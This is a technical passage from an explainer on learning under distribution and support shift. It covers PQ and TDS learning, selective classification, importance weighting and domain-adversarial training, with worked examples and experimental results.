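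With d = 2, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.0442 and 0.0005, which guarantees a test error of at most 8.9% and a training rejection rate of at most 4.5%. This guarantee is weak for such a simple rule, and barely better than the worst-case error of 10% for a learner that always answers in the running example. With 2.5 million examples of each kind, the limits fall to about 2% and 1%, but the worst-case error for a learner that always answers stays at 10%.

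Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, every PQ learner needs a number of labelled examples proportional to d/ε², compared with about d/ε when the training and test distributions are the same. Halving ε then takes four times as much data instead of about twice as much.

If even the best rule in C may be wrong on a share η of examples from each distribution, no learner can guarantee that its test error and its training rejection rate are both below √(η/8), however much data it has. For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

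### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. They then made two test sets of 48,000 images each, with new lower-case letters making up half of each set. In the first set, the other half were upper-case versions of the same letters, a region of known classes missing from the training data. For the other half of the second set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and repeated it 3,000 times, changing a single pixel slightly each time. These images stay close to the training data but concentrate on the classifier's mistakes.

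They used a simple form of URejectron, which trains one model to tell training images from test images and declines to classify the images that look most like test images. In both tests, with a suitable threshold, it declined few familiar letters and made few errors on the letters it answered. A developer can use held-out data to measure how often it declines familiar letters, but would need test labels to measure its error rate on the letters it answers.

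For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone.

| Images | Declined by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half lower-case, half upper-case | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half lower-case, half repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the upper-case letters well without seeing any in advance. Judging by the figures, it declined about 71% of them and was right about nearly all the rest. It failed on the repeated mistakes, as would any method that ignores the test inputs if someone found an input it confidently gets wrong and repeated it. Both tests used small images and eight classes, so they illustrate the method more than they show how well it would work in practice.

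### Unequal access to answers

Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when the missing inputs come from a group of people. Their example is the gender classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, which were least accurate for darker-skinned women. If a classifier declines to answer on the missing inputs, the group gets fewer wrong answers but may get hardly any answers. A classifier could refuse every user in a group that makes up 5% of users and still have a low overall rejection rate.

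They recommend collecting more diverse training data even if it costs more, or in some cases not using machine learning. Letting a classifier decline could weaken the incentive to collect those data, and the classifier could withhold answers that would have been right.

### Sequences of decisions

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to tasks such as driving, where each action affects what happens next. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in one environment but only the situations in another, as in dashcam videos that don't record the steering. If the two environments produce entirely different situations, no amount of data from the first determines what the expert would do in the second.

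Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, follows one policy that fits the expert's recorded actions. It compares that policy with a small set of others that also fit, called validators, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. A small set can be enough. If the expert's policy and 19 validators were random draws from the same distribution, the chance that the expert's policy would be the first to differ would be at most 1 in 20. Goel, Pei and Wang use game theory to extend this argument to any expert policy that fits the recorded actions.

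If Rejectron were applied separately to each step, the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth if the total cost of a run stays bounded. The guarantee covers only costs incurred before the algorithm stops, so it is useful only where stopping is safe. This is often true of driving, since a car can pull over, but not always of medical treatment.

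### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a coarser model, TDS learning. The learner receives the same data as in PQ learning but either accepts or rejects the test distribution as a whole. If it accepts, the classifier it returns must have test error at most ε. The learner must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

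A TDS learner may therefore reject all 1,000 inputs in the running example, although 800 of them lie in the training range. In return, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan found efficient algorithms for several classes of rules. The algorithms need no assumption about the test distribution, but they require the training inputs to follow a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution or random bits.

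One of the algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k features. If any moment of the test inputs differs too much from its value in training, the algorithm rejects the test inputs. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials of degree k whose average squared gap is small in training. If the moments match, that gap is also small on the test inputs, so the rule stays close to both polynomials there on average.

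Certifying accuracy under shift can be much harder than ordinary learning. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove this for monotone rules, where switching a feature on never changes the label from 1 to 0. With d features, the time for ordinary learning grows roughly as 2^√d, but every learner that certifies its accuracy under shift (a TDS learner) needs time that grows as 2^(cd), for some constant c > 0. Ignoring constants, with 100 features ordinary learning takes about 1,000 steps and TDS learning takes about 10^30.

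### How hard the computation is

Rejectron searches for a classifier that disagrees with h by solving a training problem. The training set contains n + 1 copies of each original training example with h's label, and one copy of each still-answered test input with the opposite of h's label. C may contain no rule that fits all these labels, so the algorithm must find the rule that fits best, which is computationally hard even for simple classes.

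*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a PQ learner can be built from a learner that tolerates only one-sided label noise, rather than arbitrary label noise. Its Slice-and-Dice algorithm trains a classifier and divides the inputs by predicted label. Within each part, it repeatedly trains models that select test inputs but almost no training inputs, and it declines to classify the inputs they select.

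The division matters even with four points. Suppose C contains the rules that split the plane by a line through the origin, the training inputs are u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. Every such line that avoids the points puts u and −u on opposite sides, and likewise v and −v, so no rule in C can separate the training pair from the new pair. But the classifier labels one training point and one new point 1, and a line can separate those two.

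Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning, up to polynomial factors in running time. In reliable learning, the learner must almost entirely avoid one kind of error on noisy data. PQ learning appears to be harder than learning from clean labels but easier than learning with arbitrary noise.

Parity rules, for example, are easy to PQ learn. They return 1 if an odd number of certain unknown bits are 1. If the training data contain the labels of 110 and 011, the learner can work out the label of 101, because 101 is the bitwise sum of the two, ignoring carries. The learner can answer such combinations even if they never occurred in training, and decline the rest. Conjunctions, which return 1 only if all of certain features are present, are easy to learn without shift. But an efficient way to PQ learn them would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas,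 which return 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does. Researchers have sought such a method since 1984.

### Faster algorithms for simple training distributions

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ learners whose running time is polynomial in the number of features when the error and the size of the rule are fixed. They cover decision trees when the inputs are random bits, and halfspaces, which split the input space by a single flat boundary, when the inputs are normally distributed.

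The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than in training. Nearly all the test inputs where that square exceeds a suitable threshold are outliers, so the algorithm declines them and searches again. TDS learners that use the same approach accept test sets whose total variation distance from the training distribution is up to a constant multiple of ε. Earlier TDS learners could reject a test set even when this distance was far below ε.

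*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) weakened the condition on the polynomials above and below the rule. Previous PQ learners needed the average squared gap between them to be small, but the new algorithm needs only the average gap to be small. For example, if the gap is 10 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.1 but its average square is 1.

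Iterative Chow Filtering first trains a classifier on the labelled data. It then searches for a polynomial whose average, counting only inputs that the classifier labels 1, is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. It declines to answer on the inputs responsible for the difference, does the same for the label 0, and repeats. Earlier filters compared the inputs without using the classifier's labels.

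For DNF formulas with s terms on d random bits, the running time falls from about d^√s to about d^(log² s). With a million terms, ignoring constants, the exponent drops from 1,000 to about 190. This is a large improvement in theory, but the computation is still far beyond any computer.

A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, and random bits can produce every combination, so when the training inputs come from either, no test distribution can create a support shift in the strict sense. The guarantees for these cases cover test inputs concentrated where training examples are extremely rare. The proofs also rely on detailed knowledge of the training distribution that a developer working with photographs or medical records does not have.

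### Two models with the same difficulty

Deciding whether to answer for a whole test set (TDS learning) looks easier than deciding for each input (PQ learning), but the two are computationally equivalent without assumptions about the distributions. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved this in May 2026 in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. A PQ learner was already known to give a TDS learner, and they showed how to get a PQ learner from a TDS learner.

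If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can answer every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished a set of m test inputs from training inputs. If we replace m training inputs with test inputs one at a time, the chance of acceptance falls over the m replacements, so at least one replacement causes at least 1/m of the total fall. This gives a weak test that works on a single input.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues use such tests to divide the input space into regions. The new learner declines to answer in regions where nearly all inputs come from the test distribution. It can give any answer where nearly all come from the training distribution, because few test inputs fall there. In other regions it runs the TDS learner again. If the TDS learner accepts a classifier, the new learner uses it; otherwise it divides the region further.

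The equivalence means that hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. Without assumptions about the training distribution, TDS learning halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as learning a rule that combines on the order of 1/ε halfspaces and returns 1 only if all of them do. Efficiently learning even two halfspaces combined this way was a long-standing open problem when this result appeared. Efficient TDS learning of halfspaces therefore seems to require assumptions about the training distribution.

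The learner can avoid this obstacle if it can query the labels of inputs it chooses. Klivans, Patel and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that makes these queries before it receives any test inputs. It queries the labels of random points, uses them to estimate the direction of the boundary, and classifies only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary. It then rescales the remaining training inputs and repeats the process until few are left.

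These queries can include inputs outside the training support, so they partly replace the missing data. They also require a way to label artificial inputs, which is reasonable with a simulator but less so for random images that show nothing recognisable.

### How far the theory is from deep networks

For deep networks, Rejectron's guarantee requires an impractical amount of data. Gogulapati's image classifier has about 11 million weights. If its VC dimension were also 11 million, the limit on the training rejection rate would stay above 100% until n reached nearly 2 billion. Real networks often do much better than such limits suggest, but this is not guaranteed.

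*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. The algorithms predict numbers instead of classes and, like other TDS learners, accept or reject the whole test set. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, they run in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition.

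For a broader class of networks, the running time includes a factor of 2 raised to about k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer, t is the number of layers of weights and ε is the error. With 100 units, three layers and an error of 0.1, that exponent is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The results also assume bounds on the weights, and modern networks have far more units and layers than this example.

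Developers can imitate Rejectron by training deep networks to disagree with the deployed one, as Detectron does. But Rejectron's proof requires a search that finds a strongly disagreeing classifier whenever one exists. Ordinary training may miss one, so agreement on an input does not prove that the training data determine its label.

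## Can reweighting the training data repair the gap?

Reweighting the training data cannot repair a gap in the training support, but a few labelled examples from the missing region can help a great deal. Fang and colleagues' generalised importance weighting combines such examples with reweighting. In their simplest tests, the weights had nothing to correct, and the improvement came from the added labels.

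### The weighting identity and where it fails

For an input-label pair, the importance weight is w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y). Under covariate shift the label probabilities cancel, which leaves q(x)/p(x). If p is positive wherever q is, we can multiply and divide by p without changing the risk:

R(f) = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) dx

= Σ_y ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) [q(x, y)/p(x, y)] p(x, y) dx

= E_p[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)].

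The last line is an average over the training distribution, so a developer can estimate it from training examples and choose the classifier that minimises it.

The same identity can estimate the accuracy of a finished classifier. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, tested a classifier on photographs of faces, of which 1% were blurry in the held-out data and 30% in use. A blurry photograph therefore gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and a sharp one gets 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The classifier was right on 91% of blurry photographs and 97.5% of sharp ones, so its weighted accuracy is

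0.30 × 91% + 0.70 × 97.5% = 95.55%.

The actual accuracy in use was 95.6%, while the unweighted held-out figure was 97.4%.

If the test distribution also produces pairs outside the training support, p is zero there and the division fails. The weighted average still exists, but it covers only the training support. Call it J(f). The risk covers both parts, so

R(f) − J(f) = Σ_y ∫_gap ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) dx = m × average loss in the gap.

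When the logits are finite, softmax always gives the correct class a probability below 1, so cross-entropy is always positive and J(f) is strictly below R(f) for every classifier f. With the 0–1 loss, the two are equal only if the classifier makes no errors in the gap.

In the example with inputs up to 1.25, every input between 0 and 1 has a weight of 0.8. If the classifier's error is 2% on those inputs and 50% in the gap, the weighted error is 1.6%, while the true error is 11.6%. Since all the weights are equal, minimising the weighted loss gives the same classifier as minimising the ordinary training loss, even if both densities are known exactly.

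The average weight over the training distribution is 1 − m, here 0.8, so exact weights would reveal the size of the gap. Developers often rescale the weights to average 1, as Chen and colleagues do. This hides the size of the gap and raises the estimated error only to 2%. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes how to weight cross-validation errors too, so that model selection allows for covariate shift. Weighted cross-validation has the same limitation, because its held-out examples also come from the training distribution.

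### The four squares

An objective that is too low can still lead to the right classifier. For example, if J(f) were half of R(f) for every f, the same classifier would minimise both. Fang and colleagues constructed a pair of examples in which the outcome depends entirely on labels missing from the training data.

The inputs lie in four equal squares, arranged two by two. Training inputs come only from the two squares on the left, where the label is red at the top and blue at the bottom. Test inputs come equally from all four. In the matching version, the squares on the right have the same labels as their neighbours on the left. In the reversed version, the right side is blue at the top and red at the bottom.

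Each square on the left has a test probability of 1/4 and a training probability of 1/2, so its weight is 1/2. J(f) is therefore half the training loss in both versions. A classifier that separates red from blue with a horizontal line and extends that line to the right is correct everywhere in the matching version, but wrong about both squares on the right in the reversed version. Its test accuracy in the reversed version is 50%, the same as guessing. As with rules u and v, the training data are the same in both versions. The weights are too, so changing the loss or the optimiser would not help.

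Fang and colleagues ran both versions with 200 training points and four labelled points from the test distribution, one in each square. Dynamic importance weighting, their earlier method for deep networks, used the four points only to set the weights. It did very well on the matching version but worse on the reversed version than a network trained on the four points alone. Generalised importance weighting also trained on the labelled points from the right-hand squares, and did well on both versions. One label per missing square was enough because each square has a single colour; if the colour changed within a square, one point at its centre would not show the change.

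### Weights that are finite but very large

If training examples in some region are very rare but not impossible, the identity holds but may be of little use with a finite sample. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals the number of training examples, n, when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the test inputs follow one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The average squared weight is e^(μ²), so n_eff is about n/e^(μ²). For μ = 1, n_eff is about 37% of n. For μ = 5, it would take about 72 billion training examples to match the precision of one test example.

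Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a feature that has no bearing on the label. The feature was 1 for every test example but rarely 1 in training. If it is 1 for 100 of 10,000 training examples, the ideal weights are 100 for those examples and 0 for the rest, so the effective sample size is 100. As they made the value 1 rarer in training, the error of the weighted estimate grew until it exceeded the error without weights. If the feature is never 1 in training, every weight is zero, even though the feature is irrelevant to the label.

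Their method, Mandoline, calculates weights only from yes-or-no properties that a developer considers relevant, such as whether a photograph is blurry. Ignoring the added feature reduced the relative error to 0.01. The approach resembles converting the coloured digits to greyscale and carries a similar risk, because the estimate is biased if an omitted property affects accuracy. The labelled data must also contain every combination of the relevant properties that occurs in use.

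Chen and colleagues tested a case that comes close to violating this requirement, in which the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In SNLI, a familiar dataset, a sentence made up only of words from the other sentence followed from it in all but 1.7% of cases. In HANS, a dataset designed to expose reliance on this pattern, half of the cases are exceptions. Chen and colleagues considered the task so difficult that they first moved 1% of the HANS examples into the SNLI data. Weighting by word overlap alone then gave an average error of 16.9 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Adding several other properties, including one based on standard importance weights, reduced the error to 0.6 points. Because of the moved examples, the estimate relied partly on labelled data from the poorly covered region.

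### When the unweighted model does better

Weighting reduces bias but increases variance. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) points out that weighting by the exact density ratio ignores the added variance, so it can lead to overfitting and may not improve results even on the intended test distribution. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* describes a compromise in which each weight is raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a weight of 100 becomes 10.

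How much the bias matters depends on the model. Suppose the true function is x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test inputs are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The straight line that best fits the training distribution gives 0.83 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. With importance weights, the best line gives 0.99. A straight line can't match x² everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits well. A model flexible enough to represent x² can be accurate everywhere without weights, given enough data.

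Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, study regression when the training support covers the test support but the ratio of test density to training density has no upper limit. For example, if the training density is e^(−x) and the test density is xe^(−x), for positive x, the ratio is x. They prove that if very large ratios are rare enough in training, an unweighted model's error on the test distribution is at most its error on the training distribution times a factor of order log N, plus a remainder, where N is the number of training examples. The example meets this condition because the ratio exceeds t with probability e^(−t) under the training distribution. For two normal distributions with different means, the ratio has a heavier tail and the factor is larger, but it still grows more slowly than any power of N.

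They also trained neural networks on simulated data with five features, using no weights, weights estimated from the data, or the exact density ratio. The table shows the average squared error on the test distribution at the lowest of three noise levels.

| Training examples | No weights | Estimated weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.623 | 2.080 | 0.819 |
| 1,500 | 0.265 | 0.829 | 0.394 |
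| 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.332 | 0.193 |

The unweighted network had the lowest error at every sample size and noise level. In this simulation the average squared weight is 6, so even the exact weights reduce the effective sample size to a sixth of the actual size. Xu and colleagues caution that unweighted training does not always work this well. For one restricted form of kernel regression, the unweighted model improves more slowly in use than in training on some distributions.

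Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, keep the weights but estimate them indirectly. They start with the relative density ratio,

φ(x) = q(x) / [(1 − a) p(x) + a q(x)],

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. This ratio never exceeds 1/a, which makes it easier to estimate. They then cap the highest values and convert the result back into an ordinary weight, w = (1 − a)φ/(1 − aφ). With a = 1/2, a weight of 99 corresponds to φ = 1.98, just below the limit of 2. In a gap, φ is exactly 2 and the conversion would divide by zero. The cap avoids this, but it only assigns a finite weight to a region with no training examples.

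The approach can also require a lot of unlabelled data. For the least smooth ratios that Liu and colleagues cover, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow with the square of the number of labelled examples to achieve their full set of near-optimal learning rates. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would require a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) estimate the average of a bounded function over the test distribution. They discard training examples whose estimated ratio of test density to training density exceeds a threshold B. If the density estimates are accurate and at most a share ε of test inputs have a true ratio above B/4, the error is of order ε. If we count the ratio in a gap as infinite, ε must be at least m, the share of test inputs in the gap, so a gap of 20% allows an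 error of that order. They also note that the task is impossible when the supports do not overlap at all, even if both densities are known exactly.

### Generalised importance weighting

Fang and colleagues avoid the division by zero by treating the two parts of the test support separately. Let q_in(x, y) equal q(x, y)/(1 − m) on the in-training part and 0 elsewhere. This is the density of test pairs given that they fall inside the training support. The weight for the training data is then

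v(x, y) = q_in(x, y)/p(x, y),

and the objective is

J_G(f) = (1 − m) E_p[v(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)] + m E_gap[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where E_gap is the average over test pairs in the gap. On the in-training part, (1 − m) × v × p = q, so the weighted term is exactly that part's contribution to the risk. The other term contributes the rest. J_G(f) therefore equals R(f) for every classifier, with or without a gap. If there is no gap, m is 0, v equals w, and the method reduces to ordinary importance weighting.

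Using the plain ratio w in the weighted term would count the factor 1 − m, which Fang and colleagues call α, twice, because w = (1 − m)v already includes it. In the example with inputs up to 1.25, the inputs below 1 would get a total weight of 0.64 instead of 0.8. The paper's formula makes this mistake, but the experiments are unaffected because the algorithm estimates v by comparing the training data only with test examples from the in-training part.

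The method requires a large training set and a small labelled sample from the test distribution. It works as follows:

1. Train a network briefly on the training set and use one of its hidden layers to compute features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features, and use it to divide the small sample into in-training examples and gap examples. The share of gap examples is the estimate of m.
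3. In each training step, weight the losses on the training examples so that their distribution matches the losses on the in-training examples from the small sample.
4. Add the ordinary loss on the gap examples, and update the network.

The third step is dynamic importance weighting. Estimating weights for images requires good features from a trained network, but training the network well requires the weights. Dynamic importance weighting avoids this circular dependency by updating both the network and the weights in every training step.

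The gap examples strongly influence the result. In the task of telling odd digits from even ones, the small sample had 20 images, 12 of them from the gap. Each gap image contributes 1/20 of the objective, while the whole training set contributes 8/20. With 20,000 training images, one gap image counts as much as 2,500 training images.

### The 2023 experiments

Fang and colleagues tested the method on the tasks described earlier: classifying digits as odd or even with only 0 to 3 in training (MNIST), classifying coloured digits (Color-MNIST) and classifying photographs into 20 superclasses (CIFAR-20). The small sample had two images per digit in the digit tasks and ten per subclass in CIFAR-20 (1,000 in total). The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

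| Method | MNIST, digits 0–9 in use | MNIST, digits 2–9 in use | Color-MNIST | CIFAR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample only | 78.9% | 79.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Training set first, then small sample | 88.3% | 86.3% | 80.4% | 42.8% |
| Dynamic importance weighting | 80.5% | 75.1% | 39.5% | 55.8% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 87.2% | 82.9% | 64.3% | 58.1% |
| CCSA | 94.4% | 88.8% | 80.1% | 60.9% |
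| Generalised importance weighting | 95.2% | 90.9% | 93.9% | 59.7% |

Domain-adversarial training is designed to learn features that look alike in both distributions. Classification and contrastive semantic alignment (CCSA) adds a loss that pulls together the features of examples with the same label and pushes apart the features of examples with different labels.

Generalised importance weighting did better than dynamic importance weighting on every task, by 54 points on Color-MNIST but only 4 on CIFAR-20. CCSA was the most accurate method on CIFAR-20. A version of dynamic importance weighting based on the relative density ratio trained on no gap images and reached 58.0% on CIFAR-20, less than two points behind the generalised method.

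The network's first layer suggests why the coloured digits produced such a large difference. Only generalised importance weighting learned useful patterns in all three colour channels, while most of the other methods learned weights mainly for the red channel. A red digit has nothing in its green and blue channels, so using them does not reduce the training loss. A network that ignores those channels cannot distinguish a green digit on a black background from a blank image.

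The method's lead was often larger when Fang and colleagues added a second kind of shift to the gap by changing 40% of the training labels at random. Accuracy on CIFAR-20 was then 45.5% with generalised importance weighting and 40.7% with CCSA, which had been ahead without the wrong labels. Importance weighting suits this problem well because a wrongly labelled pair that never occurs in use has an ideal weight of zero.

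They also reduced half of the classes to a hundredth of the size of the others. On MNIST with all ten digits, their method's accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 72.7% for CCSA. In the tests with unequal class sizes, however, they used the whole small sample for both terms instead of dividing it, and set m to 0.5, so these results do not test the full method.

### Errors in dividing the small sample

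On all three datasets, the scores of the one-class support vector machine formed two non-overlapping groups, so the estimates of m were accurate. Detectors usually separate missing subclasses much less cleanly, so some errors are likely. Fang and colleagues simulated such errors by moving randomly chosen examples to the wrong part. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with 20% of the training labels wrong.

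| Share of examples moved | Gap examples treated as in-training | In-training examples treated as gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| 30% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| 70% | 86.8% | 93.6% |

Treating a gap example as in-training does more harm than the reverse mistake. It stops the network from training on that example directly, and it also distorts the weights. An in-training example treated as a gap example still provides a correct label. When the detector is unsure, it is therefore safer to count an example as part of the gap.

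Fang and colleagues mention three other limitations. The small sample must come from exactly the test distribution and must not be too small. The method also uses the gap examples for both training and validation, which can lead to overfitting and make accuracy in the gap look better than it is.

Choosing two images of each digit also helped, because it guaranteed that the sample included every missing digit. A random sample of 20 images from ten equally common digits has only about a 43% chance of including all six missing digits. A developer who doesn't know what is missing cannot balance the sample this way.

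### How much of the gain comes from the new labels?

In three of the four tests, the training data lacked some kinds of input but had the right frequencies for the rest, so every training example should have the same weight, v = 1. The exact objective then amounts to ordinary training on a mixture of the training set and the labelled gap images, in the proportions 1 − m and m. In principle, the whole advantage over dynamic importance weighting therefore comes from training on the labelled gap images. Dynamic importance weighting had the same images but used them only to set weights.

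Only the test with digits 2 to 9 in use required unequal weights. The digits 0 and 1 no longer occur in that test, so their ideal weight is 0. The digits 2 and 3 each have an ideal weight of 2.

Training on the small sample alone gives poor results, so the new labels are not enough without the original training data. Training on the large set first and then on the small sample recovers 53% of generalised importance weighting's gain over dynamic importance weighting on MNIST with all ten digits in use, and 75% on Color-MNIST. But on CIFAR-20 it does 13 points worse than dynamic importance weighting, probably because the network forgets much of what it learned from the larger set.

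None of the baselines simply added the whole small sample to the training set with a fixed higher weight. The experiments therefore do not show how much the division into two parts contributes. A method in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* avoids the division by adding the weighted training loss to the direct loss on a small sample from the test distribution. If these two terms have weights λ and 1 − λ, the ideal objective under a support shift is

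λJ(f) + (1 − λ)R(f) = R(f) − λ × m × average loss in the gap.

The method then gives the gap too little weight, by a factor of 1 − λ, but it cannot put an example in the wrong part.

This method also works without labels for individual examples, learning instead from two groups of inputs with different, known shares of positive cases. If the shares are 80% and 30%, for example, the density of positive inputs is 1.4 times the first group's density minus 0.4 times the second's. Known group rates could therefore replace some individual labels in a region where labelling is expensive.

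*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) speeds up dynamic importance weighting by adjusting the weights slightly in each step instead of solving for the best ones. The method does not address the gap, because it again assumes that p is positive wherever q is and uses the small sample only to set the weights.

### Which examples should a developer label?

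When Fang and colleagues increased the training set for odd and even digits from 10,000 to 20,000 images, the accuracy of every method stayed about the same, but increasing the small sample from 10 to 20 images improved generalised importance weighting. Under a support shift, a few labelled examples from the missing region can help more than thousands from regions the training set already covers.

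Under the objective J_G, the labelled gap examples also need not come from a random sample of all test inputs. A developer can estimate m from unlabelled inputs and label only inputs from the gap. In the example with inputs up to 1.25, 100 randomly chosen inputs include about 20 from the gap. If the true error rate in the gap is 50%, an estimate from 20 labels has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points if all 100 labels are from the gap. If these labels are also used for training, the estimate will be too optimistic.

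A detector may miss part of the gap. Labelling only the inputs it flags would leave that part unlabelled and make the estimate of m too low. Labelling some randomly chosen inputs as well protects against this, although a small random sample can easily miss a rare region.

The labelled examples should also cover the different parts of the gap. In the four squares, a label in the upper right does not determine the colour of the lower right unless the developer assumes the two differ. Filling only part of a gap can also lower accuracy in the rest of it. Kempf and colleagues found that adding sketches of some classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the others.

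## Can unlabelled data from the new setting replace labels?

Unlabelled data from the new setting can replace labels only if some assumption determines which known class each new input belongs to. Several methods build such an assumption into training and often raise accuracy considerably. When the assumption is false, they can misclassify every new input with no sign of failure in anything a developer can measure.

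### Domain-adversarial training

Inputs that do not overlap can still have features that do. Converting the coloured digits to greyscale achieved this by hand. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe a way to learn such features from labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. Their network has three parts:

- A feature extractor turns each input into features.
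- A classifier predicts the label from the features.
- A domain discriminator predicts from the same features whether the input came from the training data or the test data.

One objective joins them:

E = label loss on training examples − λ × (domain loss on training inputs + domain loss on test inputs).

Each loss is an average. Training adjusts the extractor and the classifier to lower E, and the discriminator to raise it. The discriminator raises E by lowering the domain loss, so it gets better at telling the two sets apart while the extractor removes the differences that the discriminator relies on. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator allows all three to be trained with ordinary gradient descent. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation.

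The idea comes from Ben-David and colleagues' bound on test error, which adds the training error, the distance d between the input distributions, and the combined error λ of the best single classifier. (This λ is unrelated to the one in E.) A discriminator with error rate e gives a rough estimate of the distance, 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 if it separates the two sets of inputs perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

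The table shows accuracy on the test data. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained with labels from the test setting.

| Training data | Test data | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Digits blended into colour photographs (MNIST-M) | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers | House numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
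| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic traffic signs | Photographed traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

No MNIST image has a coloured background, so the first row is a support shift with m = 1. Training with unlabelled images still closed more than half of the gap. But when Ganin and colleagues trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, the method did no better than the roughly 25% accuracy they got without adaptation.

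### A perfect match with every label wrong

Suppose the training images show cats on sofas and dogs on benches, in equal numbers, and the test images show cats on benches and dogs on sofas. No combination of animal and furniture occurs in both sets. The extractor can make the features match by keeping only the animal or only the furniture.

| Features keep | Training error | Measured distance | Test error |
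|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| The furniture | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Half of the images in each set show a sofa, so the discriminator can only guess, as it does when the features keep the animal. The classifier learns "sofa means cat", which is right for every training image and wrong for every test image. The objective E has the same value in both rows, so neither longer training nor more unlabelled images would favour the features that keep the animal.

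Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example with the same structure, using the four quarters of a square. They point out that some representation in this example matches the two distributions exactly and predicts every label correctly, which is a very strong condition. Even so, knowing that such a representation exists does not help the learner find it.

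*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional version. Training inputs run from −1 to 0 and test inputs from 1 to 2. The label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so a single interval classifies both sets perfectly. The representation then adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the test inputs. Both sets now fill the range from 0 to 1, but with opposite labels, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%. In the bound, matching has reduced d, which developers can estimate, to 0, but has raised λ, which they can't estimate without test labels, from 0 to 1.

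A common check can miss the problem too. To choose settings without test labels, Ganin and colleagues label the test inputs with the adapted network, use those labels to train a second network in the reverse direction, and measure its error on held-out training examples. In the example with cats and dogs, the first network labels every test image that contains a sofa as "cat". If the second network also relies on furniture, it learns the same rule. That rule is right for all the original training images, so the measured error is zero. A single labelled test image would reveal the mistake, because the two possible solutions give different labels for every test image.

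### What a representation can discard

A representation is invertible if the input can be recovered from the features. Such a representation loses no information, but it can't create overlap, because different inputs keep different features. To create overlap, a representation must give some different inputs the same features, and the differences it discards may matter for the label.

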